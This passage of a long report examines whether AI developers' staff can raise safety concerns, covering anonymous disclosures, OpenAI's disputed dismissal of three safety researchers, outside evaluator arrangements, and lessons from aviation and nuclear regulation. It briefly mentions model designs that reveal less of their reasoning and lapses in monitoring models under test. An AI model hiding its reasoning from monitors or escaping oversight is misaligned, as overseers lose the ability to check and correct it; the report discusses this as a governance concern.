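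The 16 anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. In one case, insiders said OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days.

Anonymity reduces the risk of punishment, but it can also make a warning easier to dismiss. Suppose punishment counts as a loss of 100, and anonymity lowers the chance of punishment for disclosing outside the company from 60% to 20% and the chance of action from 30% to 20%. An anonymous disclosure is then worth making for any concern above 100, and it is better than a named one up to 400. Above 400, the extra credibility of a name is worth the risk. Anonymity would therefore lead people to report moderate concerns that they wouldn't report under their own names, which may be one reason AIWI found so many of them.

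The protection for employees who raise concerns isn't complete. According to a February 2026 report, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen leaked information. A company has a legitimate interest in finding people who leak trade secrets. But the security team is also one of the teams that handle reports under the Raising Concerns Policy, so a nervous employee may wonder whether the anonymous line is really anonymous, even if OpenAI keeps the two jobs entirely separate.

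Politicians can also pressure a company without passing a law. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI after the disputed dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

### Do leaders listen?

Some researchers say that their leaders welcome concerns about AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading AI companies and four who used to work at one. They asked about systems that could improve themselves by automating AI research. All the interviewees then at the companies said that staff regularly discussed this internally and that the companies encouraged these discussions. One was impressed that leaders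 raised the dangers themselves.

Some of the academics were more wary. One said that raising the subject in academic circles could make people think you were "a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought that a university group could lose its funding for doing so. People can evidently learn to keep quiet even without a coercive manager.

But talking about a future danger is much easier than objecting to next week's release. Several interviewees thought that people who believe strongly in very powerful AI are more likely to join these companies, so worrying about it may be a sign of fitting in rather than disagreeing. The sample was also small and not random, as 25 of the 182 people invited accepted. The interviews are good evidence that some leaders tolerate discussion of risks, but weak evidence about how they treat an objection that would cost money.

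At OpenAI, some employees' objections about security had little effect. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which reprints a New York Times report of 29 September 2026, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face. They worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that the company added no further security measures.

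Other employees raised similar concerns and told The New York Times that OpenAI had brushed them aside or acted too slowly. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but needs to move faster. The newspaper's reporters saw the messages themselves but couldn't show that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. The article discloses that the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright.

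The account of the emails describes futility more than fear. The report doesn't mention any threat, and the two employees raised their concerns with the right people and got an answer that gave the release date as the reason. This suggests that a different tone would have changed little unless the executives had also been willing to delay the release. Still, the employees spoke to the newspaper anonymously and without permission, so they presumably saw some risk in going outside the company.

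*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites five people who said that staff had warned leaders and the board about security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. For example, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some of those who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work separate, under strict access controls.

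The same two articles also contain evidence that OpenAI's leaders sometimes act on warnings. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, and the company says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. In September, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised, although acting on them was very expensive.

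Both decisions came after the attack on Hugging Face, when several governments were scrutinizing the company. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from the warnings and how much from the incident. Perhaps the warnings helped because they had already identified what needed fixing. Or researchers may have had a much better chance of being heard once the danger they feared had begun to happen, which is too late for the worst dangers.

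A company's response to a warning can depend as much on who brings it as on its content. When the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI in July that it could break into OpenAI's systems, OpenAI's head of information security called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another group reported a serious flaw through the official programme and, by its own account, made no progress until one of its members contacted friends at OpenAI and the same security chief, all of whom were helpful. A new employee may likewise get no reply to a concern that the company would readily address if a colleague with well-placed friends raised it.

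News coverage can't show how often any of this happens, because it leaves out problems that managers fix quickly. A developer could get a better estimate by having someone independent check what happened to a random sample of last year's concerns, including those raised only in conversation. It would also need an anonymous survey about concerns that staff never raised, since coercion is most likely to hide those.

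## Whether strict secrecy can coexist with open disagreement

A company can forbid its staff to share secrets without forbidding them to criticise a release. This is difficult in safety work because the criticism is often about the secret. A researcher who thinks a new design will make models harder to monitor can't fully explain why without describing the design, and the people best able to check her reasoning may work for another organisation. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say they were in roughly this position.

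### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, from late October, gives the fullest account of the background. Over the summer, some staff at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

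Korbak was dealing with METR over the attack on Hugging Face. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak says he messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's own system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He also says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

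On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak. Its security investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The investigators saw that some of the three had set messages to disappear in chats with an outside researcher, whom Balesni identifies as Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

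The three say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. The table shows what they say they heard in person and how each side has answered. It draws on the Journal, the researchers' letter and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
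|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | It had not approved Signal, but this wasn't the sole reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and using disappearing messages | He removed sensitive details and never shared company secrets | The same |
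| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

In their letter of 8 October, Korbak and colleagues also denied being The Information's source and said its article had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. They complained of a rumour about a "board-level memo" that nobody at the company had raised with them. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he believed OpenAI had fired him for spending months warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI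 agents think.

OpenAI rejects this. Its research leaders wrote in a note of 9 October (reprinted by Financial Express) that the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that they would keep forgiving good-faith mistakes. OpenAI told NPR (in a story carried by KJZZ) that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct and didn't link it to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

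Neither side has published enough for an outsider to tell how clear the rules were, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed less outspoken people for the same conduct. OpenAI hasn't released the policies it says the three broke, a description of the information, or its investigators' findings, and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers haven't released the messages, some of which have presumably disappeared.

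### What colleagues can infer

The people who still work at OpenAI are in much the same position, but they also have to decide what is safe to say next. They can draw two conclusions from a dismissal they don't understand, and either can lead them to keep quiet.

One is about the company's motives. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her employer punishes criticism. She then learns that it has dismissed three outspoken colleagues for mishandling information, without giving details. If a company that punishes critics is four times as likely to do this as one that punishes only leaks, she should now put the chance at

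(0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 31%

An honest company may also withhold the details, perhaps to protect the employees' privacy or the secret itself, so she can't be sure. But if the company had named the rule and described the breach well enough to cut the ratio from 4 to 1.2, her estimate would have risen only to about 12%.

She might instead conclude that the rule covers more than she thought, even if she doesn't suspect the company's motives. Say she sends 50 messages a year to an outside evaluator. Before the dismissals, she thought each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule and getting her fired, or about 0.5% over the year. Now she thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 per message, or nearly 5% over the year. With $2 million in unvested shares, her expected loss rises from about $10,000 to $98,000. She will probably write much less, even if she is certain that her colleagues deserved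 dismissal.

A chilling effect depends on what colleagues know about the case as well as on whether the punishment was fair. If all three researchers had deliberately sold secrets but their colleagues didn't know this, the colleagues would be just as nervous. A well-explained punishment could reassure people. Someone who has never sent a design document to a private account has less to worry about after learning that a colleague was fired for doing so.

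The right conclusion is especially hard to draw at OpenAI because the three were critics who also had many outside contacts. Colleagues who share either their views or their contacts can see a reason to be afraid. The company could help by publishing anonymous figures on how many people it has dismissed under the same policies and how many of them had never raised a safety concern. If the number were very small, though, colleagues might work out who they were.

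If a company searches personal phones, an engineer who thinks an investigator may one day read her messages will be careful about more than model designs. She may stop complaining to a friend about her boss, or asking him whether an odd result worries him too. People often decide whether a doubt is worth raising through conversations like these. A company that has to search a phone can limit the damage by having an outside lawyer look only at messages to a named person between two dates.

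### How to tell whether staff have gone quiet

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is in a good position to hear this, but the colleagues who confide in him may not be typical. OpenAI said that spirited debates happen every day. Both statements come from parties to the dispute, and neither measures how openly staff disagree.

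The obvious test for a chilling effect is to count the concerns raised before and after the dismissals. Suppose the teams that worked most closely with the three people dismissed raised 40 concerns in the three months before October and 24 in the three months after, while concerns elsewhere in the company fell by 10%. If these teams had followed the same trend, they would have raised 36, so 12 concerns seem to have gone unraised.

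But outspoken people raise a lot of concerns, so the count falls when they leave, even if nobody else changes. If the three had raised 8 of the original 40, the other members of those teams would have raised 32 before, and we would expect them to raise about 29 after. The shortfall would then be only five concerns, which could easily be chance. The comparison could also understate the effect, since everyone in the company read the news and the more distant teams may have raised fewer concerns too.

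Messages to outside evaluators are also hard to interpret. METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack in August, so staff had less reason to contact METR in October, whatever they felt about the dismissals.

An anonymous survey would be better. It could ask people whether they had held back a concern in the past month, and whether they would have raised it with a manager or with someone outside. If they are holding back only what they would have told outsiders, the main problem is probably an unclear rule on secrets. If they have also stopped criticising releases to their own managers, they probably think the company punishes criticism, and a clearer secrecy policy won't be enough. Ideally, OpenAI would have answers from before October for comparison, but even a single survey could distinguish between these problems.

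### What staff may tell an outside evaluator

Two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic announced an arrangement that gives its own staff a clearer answer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It therefore lets evaluators see much of this information and publish their conclusions.

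Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

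An Anthropic engineer can therefore assume that she may answer METR's questions unless the subject is on the list. This rule is much easier to follow than a general duty to protect sensitive information, and it makes it harder for a manager to invent a breach afterwards. The boundaries still need explaining. For example, she may wonder whether she can say that a new model writes down less of its reasoning, since this describes its behaviour but also hints at its design.

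The list has a serious drawback, because model architecture is what Balesni was worried about. An engineer at Anthropic with the same worry could follow a clear rule and still be unable to describe the problem to METR. According to the Journal, the company told staff that information about architectures has a high risk of leaking, and that may well be true. But a precise rule protects people only when they discuss permitted subjects, and some of the worst dangers may involve forbidden ones.

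OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood was more limited. It ran from 21 July to 11 August, before the dismissals, though the results came out on 22 October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff escorted them on site and lent them devices that stayed in the building. An escort makes theft harder, but an engineer may be less frank about her manager when someone from the company is in the room.

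METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what the company had redacted, and they said they expected more transparency in future. Staff who had told the evaluators about a problem therefore couldn't learn from the summary whether the evaluators had chosen to leave it out or OpenAI had redacted it.

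Anthropic's redactions have also been extensive, but readers know about them. METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a review separate from the embedded arrangement, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether a finding depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was speeding up the company's research could give others a roadmap.

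A report that marks where evidence was removed is much better for readers than one that doesn't. The marks also let the engineer who supplied the evidence see that the evaluator tried to use it. Under its embedded arrangement at Anthropic, METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material, and the company can't veto METR's findings.

OpenAI's November agreements improve on its pilot in some respects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms for six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can also take a dispute to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says the access is not "employee-like". According to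 thezvi, former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions of the embedded assessments unacceptable.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if it has independent evidence or OpenAI confirms it. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it could be awkward for staff. If only three people know about a problem, asking OpenAI to confirm it narrows the possible sources to those three. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but that helps Apollo's readers more than the employee who reported it.

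In a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang later said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. These would help if the company didn't keep a list of who attended, but they would help less if employees had reason to fear that a frank answer would later count as a leak. The company would therefore also have to promise in writing not to punish people for what they said in the interviews.

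### How aviation treats honest mistakes

The aviation industry has spent decades working out how to punish dangerous conduct without discouraging people from admitting mistakes. Its approach is usually called "just culture", a term the psychologist James Reason helped popularise in the 1990s. He thought that a promise never to punish anyone would be neither fair nor credible, because a few acts are reckless or malicious, and that people need to know which conduct will be punished.

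David Marx, an engineer who later adapted the idea for hospitals, argues that a manager should console someone who makes an honest slip, coach someone who drifts into a risky habit without appreciating the danger, and punish someone who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk. The severity of the outcome doesn't determine which response is right, since even a careful pilot can cause an accident.

Reason also recommended a substitution test, in which the manager asks whether someone else with the same training might well have done the same thing in that situation. If so, punishing one person is unlikely to prevent a repeat, and the company should look at the training or the procedure.

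Suppose a developer trying to protect its secrets finds that an evaluator has used disappearing messages with an outside expert. Before deciding what to do, it could check how many colleagues do the same. If 60 of 100 do, the company has a training problem, or an approved messaging system that people dislike. If he is the only one, and he turned the setting on just after hearing about an investigation, the explanation is more likely to be personal. Neither finding would show what the messages contained.

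Wang says she made an honest mistake and reported it at once, while OpenAI alleges repeated violations. Just culture can't establish which account is accurate, but it identifies the facts that matter for deciding: what she knew, how often it happened, whether she reported it, and what other people with the same access did.

In 2001, Denmark introduced a law that required air traffic controllers and pilots to report incidents and gave them confidentiality and immunity in return. The immunity applied if they reported within 72 hours, and it didn't cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by drink or drugs. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. The number of incidents is unlikely to have risen 60-fold, so most of the earlier ones must have gone unreported. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so immunity alone can't explain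 the rise.

European Union law requires aviation employers to adopt internal rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives. An AI developer could do the same for information security, so that the people who must follow the rule on outside contacts help define what counts as reckless.

The comparison with air traffic control is weaker where spies are concerned. A controller who reports bringing two aircraft too close together rarely intends to do it again, but a spy could claim that a theft was an accident. A leak is also hard to reverse, however quickly someone reports it. A developer might therefore forgive accidental disclosures that staff report promptly, but still investigate a second one closely.

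Just culture is also mainly about people's own errors. A researcher who thinks the chief executive is about to release a dangerous model hasn't made an error to report. The American nuclear industry is a closer comparison for protecting criticism.

### Nuclear plants where staff are afraid to speak

Staff at US nuclear plants may not publish details of a plant's defences, because these could help someone attack it. They can still take a safety concern that involves those details to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has authority to see them.

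In 1996, after serious complaints of retaliation at nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out what it calls a safety-conscious work environment. Staff should be able to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and managers should review the concerns promptly, give them the right priority and tell staff the outcome. The commission's 2005 guidance recommends training supervisors, offering a way to raise concerns outside the chain of command, and using surveys and interviews to find out whether staff use it. The guidance isn't binding, although retaliation is illegal.

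The guidance is particularly relevant to disputed dismissals because it suggests that senior people review a proposed punishment before it happens. They should ask whether the reason is legitimate, whether colleagues might see the punishment as retaliation, and what the company could do to prevent that. A company can have a legitimate reason for a punishment and still handle colleagues' perceptions of it badly. Under the NRC's rules, raising a concern doesn't protect someone from dismissal for a legitimate reason, so a company doesn't have to keep a critic who broke its rules.

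If the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission thinks that staff at a plant are afraid to speak, it can send the company a public letter about a "chilled work environment" and ask how the company will fix the problem. It doesn't have to prove that any particular employee suffered retaliation. The OpenAI dispute is hard to resolve because it requires establishing why somebody lost his job, but inspectors can find out whether people are afraid without settling that question.

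Watts Bar, a nuclear plant in Tennessee, received such a letter in March 2016. In November 2015, operators had gone ahead with part of a reactor startup despite doubts, and the water level in the vessel that controls the reactor's pressure rose unexpectedly. After interviewing staff, the NRC concluded that operators didn't feel free to raise safety concerns by every available route without fear of retaliation, and that they felt pressure from managers outside the control room.

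In July 2017, the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, accepted a binding order that covered all its nuclear plants and included training and independent checks on the working environment. The order settled a finding that the company hadn't properly carried out a 2009 order to review disciplinary action for its effect on employees' willingness to speak, which is the kind of review the guidance recommends. In November 2020, the NRC proposed fines of about $900,000 over the startup and the inaccurate information the regulator had later received about it.

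The letter made the fear among Watts Bar staff public within about four months of the startup, which no outside body could easily have done at an AI developer. But the case took years to resolve, and it doesn't show how many other plants have staff who keep quiet out of fear and whom inspectors never hear about. It also doesn't show that the letter made Watts Bar safer.

### What the safeguards would cost

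The easiest practice for an AI developer to borrow from these examples is probably a written list of secrets, with staff allowed to discuss everything else with approved evaluators. Someone has to keep the list up to date, and cautious lawyers will want to add to it. If it grows to cover every unreleased model, the rules will be clear, but staff will be able to discuss almost nothing.

They also need someone who can quickly answer questions about cases the list doesn't settle. If 200 safety staff each ask two questions a week and each answer takes 15 minutes, the company needs about two and a half full-time people to answer them. The answers should be in writing. Balesni says he had authorisation to talk to Greenblatt, and a written record of what that authorisation covered would help whichever side is right. Preferably, the person answering should not be an executive whose decisions staff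 want to criticise.

Reviewing a dismissal beforehand takes time, and a security chief may object that a real thief could use that time to copy more files. The company can solve most of this problem by suspending the person's access at once and deciding on the punishment later. For someone on $400,000 a year, a three-week review would cost about $23,000 in pay. Colleagues will still notice the suspension and draw conclusions, so the review should be quick.

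Explaining a dismissal afterwards is harder, because it can invade someone's privacy, invite a lawsuit or confirm the secret that leaked. A company can often avoid these problems by explaining the rule instead of the case. It could tell all safety staff that sending unreleased design details to a personal account is grounds for dismissal, that using the wrong messaging app once is grounds for a warning, and that criticising a release is grounds for neither. Colleagues would still not know what the dismissed people did, but they would know which actions could put their own jobs at risk.

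None of these measures helps an employee whose concern involves a subject she is forbidden to discuss, such as a design that hides a model's reasoning. She needs someone outside her chain of command who is allowed to hear the secret. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee could fill this role if it had members or advisers with enough technical knowledge. Alternatively, the company could let a few outside evaluators see the design.

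The risk of telling evaluators about a secret design depends on how many people already know it. Suppose 500 employees know and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, so the company can expect half a leak a year. Evaluators may be more likely to leak it because they also talk to rivals. If each is ten times as likely to leak as an employee, telling six of them would add 0.06 expected leaks a year, an increase of 12%. If only 20 employees know, the company can expect 0.02 leaks a year, and telling the same six evaluators would quadruple that. The security argument for excluding evaluators is therefore strong when only a handful of people know the secret, and fairly weak when hundreds of employees discuss it every day.
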